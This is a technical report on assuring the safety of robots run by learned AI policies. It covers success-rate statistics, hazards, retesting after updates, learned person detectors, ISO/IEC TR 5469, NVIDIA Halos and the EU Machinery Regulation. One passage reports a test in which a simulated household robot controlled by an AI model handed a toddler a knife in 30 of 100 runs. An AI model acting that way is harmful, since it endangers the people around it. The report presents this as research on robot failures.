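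In November 2026, six AGIBOT G2 robots spent 24 hours working in a convenience store. They completed 1,730 tasks, including making 147 coffees, and four of the six passed the trial, according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a Chinese news report. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, writes that one of the other two could not get past a full rubbish bin and left the store, and the other could not stock shelves. He advises buyers to ask how often a robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

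Software can also monitor a learned policy for signs of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour or stalled progress, without needing examples of past failures. With such a monitor, a robot could pause and ask for help before it drops a part. This improves reliability, but the safety system still can't depend on the monitor.

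### How few trials stand behind a success rate

Researchers often test a policy only a few dozen times per task. If it succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, a good approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n).

The table applies this formula to results from *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures that reports 40 trials per task on a small arm. ACT and SmolVLA are two other learned policies.

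| Policy and task | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, handling Lego | 3 of 40 | 8% | 3% to 20% |
| π0.5, arranging objects | 9 of 40 | 22% | 12% to 38% |
| ACT, arranging objects | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| SmolVLA, arranging objects | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50% to 78% |

SmolVLA was clearly better than π0.5 at arranging objects, but 40 trials are too few to show that it was better than ACT.

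The confidence interval narrows slowly as trials are added. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a success rate of 92% across eight tasks, for which the confidence interval is 88% to 95%. Each task had only 30 trials, and even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of 89%. An AI model helped write the programs but took no part in the trials. They were ordinary programs, so a reviewer could at least read them.

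The interval covers only chance. It does not allow for a new batch of parts or a dirty camera lens, which may matter more.

### Hazards that limits on motion miss

A safety system that limits speed, force and workspace can't detect a wrong action that stays within those limits. For example, the policy could loosen the robot's grip on a 3 kg part 1.2 m above the floor while the arm stays within every limit. The part would land at nearly 5 m/s with about 35 joules of energy, more than 20 times what the contact limits allow for the chest. If the arm was moving sideways at 1 m/s, the part would land half a metre to the side.

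A protective stop can also make a robot drop the part it is holding. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Gill-Lakhowal warns that stopping partway through an action can create its own risks. A gripper that stays closed without power reduces this danger, but it doesn't help if the robot has only half grasped the part.

A badly placed part can injure someone long after the robot has moved away. If the policy leaves a piece of sheet metal sticking out over the side of a bench, the edge may cut a passing worker. A fixture that accepts the part in only one position, or a sensor that checks its position, protects against this better than a lower speed limit.

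In a more extreme example from *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household robot controlled by the AI model Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate doesn't show how often this would happen in everyday use. Contact limits wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because a robot can stay within all of them while delivering a knife slowly and gently. A factory robot that offered a worker a tool blade first would pose a similar hazard.

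Hazards are harder to list when a learned policy improvises. Generalist has seen its GEN-1 model shake a bag to settle the contents and reach for falling objects, and acknowledges that such behaviour can be a liability as well as a strength.

A policy may also move the robot towards people for no good reason. If it does so in one 30-second cycle out of 20, and each protective stop takes up 20 seconds, the robot loses only about 3% of its working time but stops 48 times in an eight-hour shift. Workers who have to restart it each time will be tempted to disable the scanner.

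Needless approaches also make a failed stop more dangerous. In the earlier tray example, a policy that moved towards the worker's hand on one visit in two, instead of one in ten, would raise the chance of lasting injury after a failed stop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 per visit. The PFH would not change. The policy can therefore affect the risk of injury even though it has no safety function. An assessor should set the required performance level as if the policy might make any movement that the safety system permits.

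### Assessing tasks that nobody fixed in advance

A policy like π0.7 can take on a new task from a written instruction, so an assessor can't list every movement or even every task. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

One practical approach is to assess a set of limits instead of a task. The integrator specifies which objects and tools the robot may handle, how heavy, sharp or hot they may be, where the robot may move and who may be nearby. The assessment is then based on the worst combination those limits allow, so it covers any task that stays within them. A task that exceeds them needs a new assessment.

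The most dangerous object the robot is permitted to handle determines its speed for every task. In the earlier example, a Franka Panda arm that could clamp a hand was limited to 0.22 m/s, or to 0.06 m/s if a sharp edge pressed on the hand. If the permitted objects include one sharp part, the robot must either work at the lower speed whenever it could trap a hand or keep away from people. Two narrow sets of limits, one for blunt parts near people and one for sharp parts behind a barrier, may be more useful than one broad set.

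The learned policy can't be the only thing that limits where the robot moves, how fast it moves and what it picks up. For example, keeping knives out of the workspace is better protection than instructing the robot never to pick them up. Safety-rated limits can enforce the permitted area and speed, and physical measures such as locked tool cabinets and parts bins with small openings can control what the robot is able to pick up.

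The assessor also needs to know how each action can end safely. Gill-Lakhowal recommends first checking that existing safety functions cover these endings. The tester then withdraws the robot's permission to act at random moments and compares what it does with the approved plan. If 300 random interruptions all end safely, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such interruptions end unsafely. The result applies only to the mix of tasks in the test.

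### What to test again after retraining

Developers may retrain a policy every few days. A Physical Intelligence customer had a working policy for smoothing the edges of metal spacers after four days of repeated training and testing. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*, a Chinese report on a July 2026 conference, 董 writes that AGIBOT has used reinforcement learning across a hundred robots at once.

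Retraining can make a policy worse. When Amin and colleagues trained their policy to assemble boxes, the number completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second. They also started each round from the same general-purpose model instead of the previous round's policy, so good results from one round's policy are only weak evidence about the next.

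If the safety system is truly independent, retraining does not change its PFH, the arm's stopping distance or the force at which it stops. The integrator needs to confirm that the settings are the same but doesn't have to repeat every measurement. The policy's behaviour needs new tests, and other changes made at the same time may affect the safety system too:

| Change | Safety measurements to repeat | Behaviour to test again |
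|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same limits | None, after checking the settings | Drops, placement, needless approaches, interventions |
| Heavier or sharper objects | Contact force and pressure, stopping distance | The same, with the new objects |
| Higher speed limit | Contact force, stopping distance, separation distance | The same, at the new speed |
| New gripper | Contact force and pressure, grip after a power loss | All tasks that use the gripper |

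Changing the policy can lead to the other changes in the table. GEN-1 folds boxes 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, and a buyer who wants that speed may ask the integrator to raise the speed limit. A new policy may also hold objects differently. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped cloth from directly above, whereas the human demonstrators on another robot had tilted the gripper. With sheet metal, a new grip could expose a different edge, so the integrator would have to check the contact pressure again.

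Testing for rare errors takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a policy drops fewer than one part in 1,000, a plant needs about 3,000 placements without a drop. At 12 seconds per placement, the test takes 10 hours. At ten minutes, the time limit for Amin and colleagues' box assembly, it takes 500 hours. The plant has to start the count again for every new version of the policy.

A plant that uses a cloud-hosted policy should insist on a fixed version and decide for itself when to change it. An overnight update could replace a tested policy with an untested one, although Physical Intelligence presents its ability to update models rapidly as an advantage. The plant can first try the new version behind a barrier, on a standard set of tasks that includes every recorded failure, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

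## Learned person detection as a safety function

In most workplaces, a robot's safety system uses a light curtain or a laser scanner to detect people and stop the robot. Some manufacturers now want to use a neural network that finds people in camera images instead. The network then becomes part of a safety function, and if it fails to detect someone, the robot keeps moving. Agility's Digit 5, which the company intends for work without barriers, will rely on this kind of learned detection.

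### Misses with nothing broken

A network can fail to detect a crouching worker even when the camera, processor and wiring all work as designed. This is a systematic failure, which the PFH calculation leaves out, so a camera system that never recognises anyone in a rain cape could still have an excellent calculated PFH.

Hardware faults may be the smaller worry. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, cites research showing that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, such as a bit that flips in memory. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

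For ordinary software, the standards control systematic failures through the development process, starting with a written specification. A neural network has training examples instead of a specification. Adding pictures of kneeling people to correct one weakness can change how the network handles everyone else, so developers cannot verify each correction separately. A network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Researchers have changed a network's answer just by putting stickers on an object.

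Errors also cluster in unusual conditions. Suppose a network misses one approaching person in 10 million in ordinary light, but one in 1,000 when the sun shines into the camera, which happens in 1% of approaches. Overall, it misses about one person in 100,000, and 99% of the misses occur in glare. Tests run only on overcast days would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of about 100.

Scores for single images can also mislead. If a network misses the person in 1% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of missing someone in five images in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But five images taken within half a second show the same person in the same pose and light, so a network that misses the person in the first image will probably miss them in the rest.

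### Three million hours without a miss

PL d requires dangerous failures to happen less than once per million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a person detector meets this limit, a maker needs about three million test hours without a dangerous miss. This figure again comes from the zero-failure bound.

| Level | Dangerous misses must stay below | Hours needed without a miss |
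|---|---|---|
| PL b | 10 per million hours | 300,000 |
| PL c | 3 per million hours | 1 million |
| PL d | 1 per million hours | 3 million |
| PL e | 0.1 per million hours | 30 million |

A hundred systems running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach three million hours. One miss would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

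Counting approaches makes more sense than counting hours, because hours in which nobody comes near the robot provide no evidence about misses. At the tray in the earlier example, the worker reaches in six times an hour, so PL d allows fewer than one miss in 6 million approaches, and the test needs 18 million. Staging an approach every ten seconds would take 50,000 hours instead of three million, but the same few actors walking past the same camera do not provide 18 million independent tests.

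TR 5469 suggests a more efficient method, making rare but dangerous conditions more common in tests than in real use. In the glare example, testers need 30,000 hours of glare without a miss to show that glare adds less than one dangerous miss per million working hours. They can produce the glare with a lamp instead of waiting three million hours for it to occur naturally. The method works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, so TR 5469 ties the test data to the risk assessment. Every hazardous scenario needs enough diverse test data to cover its reasonable variations, and small changes to the input should not change the result.

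Even a thorough test measures performance only under the conditions at the time. A replacement camera, new lamps or a change of season can make the images differ from the training data, a problem engineers call data drift.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor watches the same area, and either sensor can stop the robot. A person is then in danger only if both miss. If their misses are independent, the probabilities multiply:

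chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂.

With a limit of one in 6 million, each sensor may miss one approach in about 2,450. Testers can demonstrate that with about 9,000 approaches per sensor without a miss, using 97.5% confidence for each sensor so that both limits hold together with 95% confidence. At six approaches an hour, the test takes 1,500 hours instead of three million hours.

Now suppose the two sensors are cameras facing the same way. Each misses one approach in 100,000 in ordinary light and one in ten in glare, which is present 0.4% of the time. Each camera's average is still about one miss in 2,450. But the glare reaches both cameras at once, and while it lasts, both miss the same approach one time in 100. Overall, both miss about one approach in 25,000, which is 240 times the limit, or about one dangerous miss every 4,200 hours. Accurate miss rates for each camera alone would not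 reveal this problem.

Replacing one camera with a radar removes the glare problem, because radar does not depend on light, but the two sensors can still fail from other shared causes. A stack of pallets may hide a worker from both, or both may depend on one power supply. Two networks trained on the same pictures are likely to overlook the same people. TR 5469 recommends diversity in the development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and type of sensor.

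Showing by testing alone that two sensors are independent would bring back the original amount of testing, because misses shared by both sensors must also stay below one in 6 million approaches. The designer has to use the physics of the sensors and the design of the system to argue that the sensors are independent, then use tests to look for mistakes in the argument.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

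TR 5469 classifies a use of AI by how the safety function depends on it (the usage level) and by how well existing methods can assure it (the technology class). The robot examples in this section are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides whether a person is near and stops the robot |
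| A2 | Works inside the safety system but does not make its decisions | A network checks whether a scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates part of the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the robot before anyone reaches the scanner's zone |
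| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network sorts images for a production report |

For Class I technology, developers can follow existing safety standards. Class II technology meets those standards only in part, so the developer has to find additional requirements and tests to cover the rest. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough, so there is no recognised way to use it at levels A1 to C. Developers can use all three classes at level D, because the conventional safety measures there do not depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

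Deep-learning models are likely to be Class II or III, even when the software library that runs them is Class I. A network that detects people at level A1 is therefore acceptable only if its developer can justify Class II. TR 5469 defines the boundary between Classes II and III in words and gives no number of test hours or permitted misses, so two assessors could classify the same network differently.

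The boundary between levels C and D is also open to argument. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) assigns level D to a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread, because an independent emergency shutdown works without it. But the forecasts are meant to make that shutdown less frequent, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. On that reading, a learned policy that needlessly approaches people also belongs at level C, even if a separate safety system protects them. Its developers would then need to assure its behaviour, although it has no safety function.

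### The specification still in draft

Nobody can certify a product against a technical report, because it provides information rather than requirements. ISO and IEC are writing the requirements in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI says the work is being done because existing safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively and companies find AI hard to adopt.

The specification has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Developers will have to use it together with the ordinary safety standards.

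No part of TS 22440 was in force by late 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April. In a June webinar, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) warned that the content might still change, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. They also noted that TR 5469 leaves gaps without recommendations. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) gave their verdict on TR 5469 in the title of their paper, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

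Agility Robotics, which is helping to write TS 22440, wants the specification to require two kinds of evidence. Makers would measure how well a model performs, including how reliably the system detects the model's failures, and they would keep monitoring after deployment for drift and unanticipated conditions. Monitoring matters because no affordable test before launch covers three million hours. But if the robots work among people while the evidence accumulates, those people bear the risk.

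### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

On 22 June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware, software and inspection services. Agility, the first company to use it, is building the IGX Thor computer and the Halos Core operating software into its own system for detecting people.

IGX Thor has a main processor for neural networks and a separate "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections. In a technical article, NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, which corresponds to PL e. If a fault or an overload stops the main processor, the island can still act.

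NVIDIA also offers a design for using cameras mounted around a building. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds a problem, the robot's own safety functions take over.
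3. Another program combines the events from several cameras, discards any that arrive too late and passes on those with high confidence.
4. Decision logic on the safety island stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily mutes the robot's own safety functions.

The main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, its sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. The cameras monitor the loading area behind it. If they detect nobody there and the forklift is inside the trailer, the safety island mutes the forklift's sensors and lets it work at full speed. When a worker enters the area, the island turns the sensors back on.

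Because the cameras can mute the forklift's onboard sensors, a single miss by the network can endanger a person. If the cameras could only slow or stop the forklift, a person would be in danger only if the cameras and the onboard sensors both failed. The ability to mute the sensors would probably move the network from usage level C to A1.

The safety island applies its rules very dependably, but it can't correct the missed detection because it receives the same input when a worker is overlooked as when the loading area is empty. The high confidence threshold that prevents needless stops can also reject a faint but correct detection. The forklift's sensors need to come back on even if the software discards a late warning that someone has entered.

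If the monitor caught 90% of dangerous misses in time, the network could miss people ten times as often, and demonstrating PL d would take 300,000 hours instead of three million. The maker would also have to demonstrate that the monitor catches 90%. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) recommends that cars combine a complex network that engineers can't verify with a simple monitor that they can. A monitor that detects unfamiliar input is well suited to problems such as steam on a lens or a failed lamp, but it is much less likely to react when the network confidently misses someone in a clear, ordinary picture.

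### Who has checked what

NVIDIA calls the trailer-loading example a safety concept that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, has inspected. Such an inspection is an outside review of the design and its safety argument. It does not establish how often the network misses people in a particular loading bay.

Sonair's ADAR, a 3D ultrasonic sensor, is certified as a product to SIL 2 and PL d, with a PFH below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to Robotics 24/7's *Sonair unveils world’s first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for human-robot collaboration*. Adding the UR5e's safeguard stop, which has a PFH of 1.20 × 10⁻⁷, gives a total below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, well within PL d.

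Certification of a robot covers safety functions built into the whole machine, but the installed application still needs its own approval. The TÜV certificate for two mobile robots from the Danish maker MiR covers 13 safety features, including person detection (RoboticsTomorrow, *Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) Achieves International TÜV Certification for Safety Features*, 2023). Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* reports that the MR-1 arm has 47 built-in safety functions certified to PL d, including one that detects nearby objects.

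Halos had not reached the last of these stages at its launch. TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos software to see whether they were ready for certification. TÜV SÜD had inspected the underlying chip and Halos Core, but against ISO 26262, the standard for cars. Digit had not yet received its final certification either.

Before that, Agility is having Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity inspected by the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which NVIDIA runs. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the lab as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020. The accreditation covers the lab's competence and impartiality, not any individual robot. The lab checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos parts correctly and issues an inspection certificate. The customer takes this certificate to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL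 Solutions or exida, which decides whether to certify the finished system.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result, because a failed inspection could lose it a sale. It also says it convenes the group writing TS 22440. The practical case for the lab is that few outsiders know the hardware as well, and that a certifier gains little by examining the same chip for every customer. The lab's certificate is reasonable evidence that a robot maker has connected the parts correctly, but a buyer should want the outside certifier to check the detection network's miss rate by examining the test data directly.

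At least one AI camera has a safety certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification for a sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a danger zone, and describes it as the first camera sensor of its kind. SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, which is below the PL d usually required for a robot's protective stop.

### Laser scanners, radar and 3D cameras

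A conventional sensor can miss people too, but its limits are easier to find. A laser scanner measures how long its light takes to return from an object, whatever the object is, so its maker can test it with the darkest and thinnest target it has to detect. There is no equivalent test target for a neural network, because nobody knows which combination of clothing, pose and background it will handle worst.

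Flat laser scanners dominate safety functions on mobile robots, according to All About Industries. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* announces a certificate for SICK's outdoorScan3, which has to detect people in fog, rain and snow. A flat scanner scans only one plane, so the earlier separation distance included 1.12 m for a person's reach.

Radar works through dust, darkness and smoke. AI CERTs describes a system from Algorized and KUKA built on a SIL 2-certified radar module from Texas Instruments. An AI model sorts the radar signals into people, robots and fixed objects and predicts what the people will do, but the module's certificate does not cover those predictions. Stockhausen (2026) reports in *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* that the Stuttgart company Waveye proposes imaging radar, a more detailed kind, to help humanoids detect people.

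A time-of-flight 3D camera measures the distance to each point in its view. McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, describes how Sensory Robotics uses such cameras in place of fences around industrial arms. Its SR-1 system is certified to PL d. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that restarting a conventional cell after someone enters can take up to ten minutes.

| Sensor | Main advantage | Main weakness | Certified example |
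|---|---|---|---|
| Flat laser scanner | Simple to test, long experience | Sees one plane | SICK outdoorScan3 |
| Radar | Does not need light or clear air | Less detail, stray reflections from metal | Texas Instruments module, SIL 2 |
| 3D camera | Sees hands and bodies at any height | Objects block its view, strong light can interfere | Sensory Robotics SR-1, PL d |
| 3D ultrasonic sensor | Works in any light, covers a volume | Soft materials reflect less sound | Sonair ADAR, SIL 2 and PL d |

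The certificates do not rank the four types, since a scanner can have PL d while an arm passes unnoticed above its plane.

### Whether AI should ever carry a safety function

Michael Bearman argues in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) that AI can make a warehouse more productive but should not be responsible for protecting people. The testing burden is the best argument for this view. Nobody has published a record of three million hours for a learned person detector on a robot, and a conventional sensor can already stop the machine. Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute that develops AI-based person detection, accepts that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings.

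The opposing view is that a robot can't do some kinds of work if it stops for every nearby object. Quartz quotes Amit Goel of NVIDIA as saying that a cage, or a sensor that halts the robot, "is not enough for a humanoid robot". A humanoid that stops whenever someone comes close can't pass them a tool or share a load. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that is meant to improve on light barriers, partly by distinguishing people from other objects.

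In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, sees merit both in using AI in safety functions and in leaving it out. Kindermann expects that anyone who used it today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. One day, an engineer may instead have to explain why they left out AI that could have prevented the accident.

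Certified 3D sensors have weakened the case for AI where the robot only needs to stop or slow down. A conventional sensor can now monitor an open area without a fence, although it may stop the robot for a trolley as well as for a person. An additional neural network that can only make the robot more cautious is useful there, and it needs much less evidence than one that can mute another sensor.

The case for AI is stronger in work that involves contact, because a distance sensor can't tell a hand from the tool it is holding. If a network without a proven miss rate has to make that distinction, the robot should be slow and weak enough that a mistake does no harm. A light arm can achieve this by staying within the contact limits. Moving its arms gently isn't enough for Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg and could still fall on the person.

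## The EU Machinery Regulation and machine-learned safety functions

European law allows a neural network to carry out a safety function, but the makers of some networks will need an outside body's approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires this approval for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The legislators did not define that phrase, and it is disputed whether it includes a network that developers train once and then freeze.

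Some documents give an earlier starting date. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives 14 January 2027, but a correction in July 2023 moved the date to 20 January, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change it. There is no transition period in which makers can choose between the Directive and the Regulation. Dealers may keep selling robots that the maker first supplied under the Directive, but every unit first supplied on or after 20 January 2027 must meet the Regulation, even if the model is years old.

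### Who assesses a robot

The manufacturer has to show that a machine conforms, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer. ISO treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine, so the manufacturer of a finished robot cell is usually the integrator. The procedure depends on Annex I, a list of higher-risk products:

| Product | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
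| Not in Annex I, which includes most robots | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B, which includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards for that product cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them. Otherwise a notified body must take part |
| Annex I, Part A, which includes self-evolving safety functions | A notified body must always take part |

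A notified body is a test or certification organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. It must be independent of the products it assesses, so NVIDIA's inspection lab could hardly act as one for robots built on NVIDIA's parts.

Two items in Part A concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components sold separately, including standalone software. Item 6 covers machinery with a built-in learned system that has not been sold separately, and the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole robot. A robot maker that buys an approved component does not need a second approval just for building it in.

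The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

- The notified body examines and approves a design, and the manufacturer makes sure that production matches it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.
- The notified body examines each unit, which suits one-off machines.

None of these procedures sets a maximum miss rate. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. No person detector can meet that requirement literally, but when the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the design only has to come as close as possible. The notified body therefore has to judge what is close enough, and ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification for AI in safety functions, is still a draft.

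### What "self-evolving" means

Items 5 and 6 refer to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A narrow reading limits this to systems that keep learning in use, while a broad reading also includes frozen networks.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough without the term "self-evolving". Annex III also mentions a machine's "learning phase", rules the machine generates, and hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour after sale. A frozen network has no learning phase after sale and generates no new rules.

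The recitals in the signed *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) give some support to both sides, though recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network fits the first half of this exclusion because it can no longer learn, but arguably not the second, because it got its behaviour from training data rather than a programmer's rules.

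According to Recital 54, the legislators wanted outside assessment because data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity could make harm more likely or more severe. A frozen detector trained only on pictures taken on overcast days, for example, might miss people in glare. Such a detector is both data-dependent and opaque.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading on similar grounds. It says the unpredictability comes from the training process, whether or not training continues after sale. It also points out that the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen, so the rule would affect very few products on the narrow reading. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from the broad reading, but that does not make its argument wrong. A stronger objection is that the European Commission can add frozen networks to Annex I through a delegated act, a kind of secondary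 legislation, so nobody has to stretch the existing wording to cover them.

The Commission's official guide does not yet cover AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026 and will not be legally binding.

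The narrow reading fits the regulation's wording better, although the broad one is closer to the legislators' purpose. Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation. If they reject the narrow reading, a maker that relied on it will have sold robots without a compulsory approval, so a cautious maker of a frozen detector would involve a notified body anyway.

### Three robots under both readings

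The practical difference between the readings is smaller than the argument suggests, because some frozen detectors need a notified body for another reason:

| Robot | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller behind a conventional safety system | Manufacturer's own assessment | Manufacturer's own assessment |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body for now, under Part B | Notified body, under Part A |
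| Frozen person detector, built into its maker's own robot | Manufacturer's own assessment | Notified body, for the detector |
| Person detector that learns in service | Notified body | Notified body |

If a learned controller has no safety function, items 5 and 6 do not apply to it, but Annex III still does. A part that the robot is holding must not fall, and a lost network connection must not create a hazard, which matters for a policy hosted in the cloud. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". That requirement is not limited to safety functions, so on the broad reading it applies to a frozen policy too. A policy that accepts new tasks from written instructions would then need a task definition that covers enough tasks to be useful but is still narrow enough to assess.

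If a learned policy keeps a humanoid upright during a protective stop, however, it helps to perform a safety function. On the broad reading, the robot then falls under item 6 even if the policy is frozen.

A frozen detector sold separately falls under Part B because it is a protective device that detects people. Its maker could assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation. The maker therefore needs a notified body on either reading.

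A detector that a robot maker develops and builds into its own robot is not a separate product, so Part B probably does not apply to it. Whether anyone outside the company has to examine the network then depends on how the regulation is read. It would be odd for the same network to need outside approval in a separate wall-mounted unit but not inside a walking robot, which is a good reason for the Commission to settle the question.

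A detector that adjusts itself using data from the site is self-evolving under any reading of the Regulation. Annex III forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazard, so the manufacturer would have to show that no permitted adjustment could make the detector miss more people. That is hard to show for a network whose adjustments nobody can verify separately.

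If the maker instead retrains the network on its own premises and sends out a new version each month, the machine is not changing itself, so on the narrow reading each version is another frozen detector.

The Regulation also requires a machine to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A self-evolving machine with a software-based safety system must also keep data on safety decisions for one year. A detector that makes ten decisions a second for 2,000 hours a year makes 72 million decisions. The yes-or-no answers would be easy to store, but investigators would also need the images to find out why the detector missed someone.

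### The status of the 2025 robot standards

The legal benefit of building to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, described earlier, is called presumption of conformity. It comes only from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Makers may use other methods, but must then show in their technical file how the product meets each requirement.

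Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 gained a presumption of conformity under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed them. IBF Solutions notes that an unresolved copyright issue had put the listing in doubt. The same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so the presumption lasts 135 days.

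The September listing therefore gives the two standards no status under the Regulation. References to the old Directive count as references to the Regulation, but that rule cannot restore a list the Commission has repealed. A robot cell built to ISO 10218 will lose the presumption of conformity on 20 January unless the Commission lists the standards again under the Regulation by then. The integrator can still assess most cells without a notified body and use the standard as evidence of good practice.

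The loss would matter more for scanners and safety controllers in Part B. Their makers may assess their own products only if suitable harmonised standards exist. Without a new list, they would need a notified body for products they can now assess themselves.

The European Commission asked for new standards in January 2025. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) include robotics, with provisions for machine-learned safety functions. The European standards bodies had until 20 January 2026 for the priority standards and have until 2034 for the rest. If standards are late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect. A new listing of ISO 10218 would still leave out the hazards of walking robots, which ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover.

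### When a software change makes a new manufacturer

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected, including a new conformity assessment. The change can be purely digital. It counts as substantial if it meets three conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
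- The danger requires either extra guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

Retraining a policy within the same limits will not normally meet the third condition, but running the robot faster with the new policy could, because a faster robot needs more clearance. In the earlier separation example, an arm moving at 1 m/s needed 2.34 m. At 1.5 m/s with the same braking force, it needs 2.96 m. If the existing scanner can cover the larger zone, the plant has to change only the scanner's settings. If the plant has to add a scanner and alter the safety system to use it, the change is substantial unless the manufacturer planned for it. New walking software that made a humanoid less stable could also be a substantial change if the robot needed further measures to stay upright.

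Updates that the manufacturer planned before sale are not substantial modifications, but under recital 32 the original risk assessment should address them. A useful update plan would specify what may change, which tests each new version must pass and how to restore the old one. A sentence in the manual reserving the right to update the network would not satisfy the recital.

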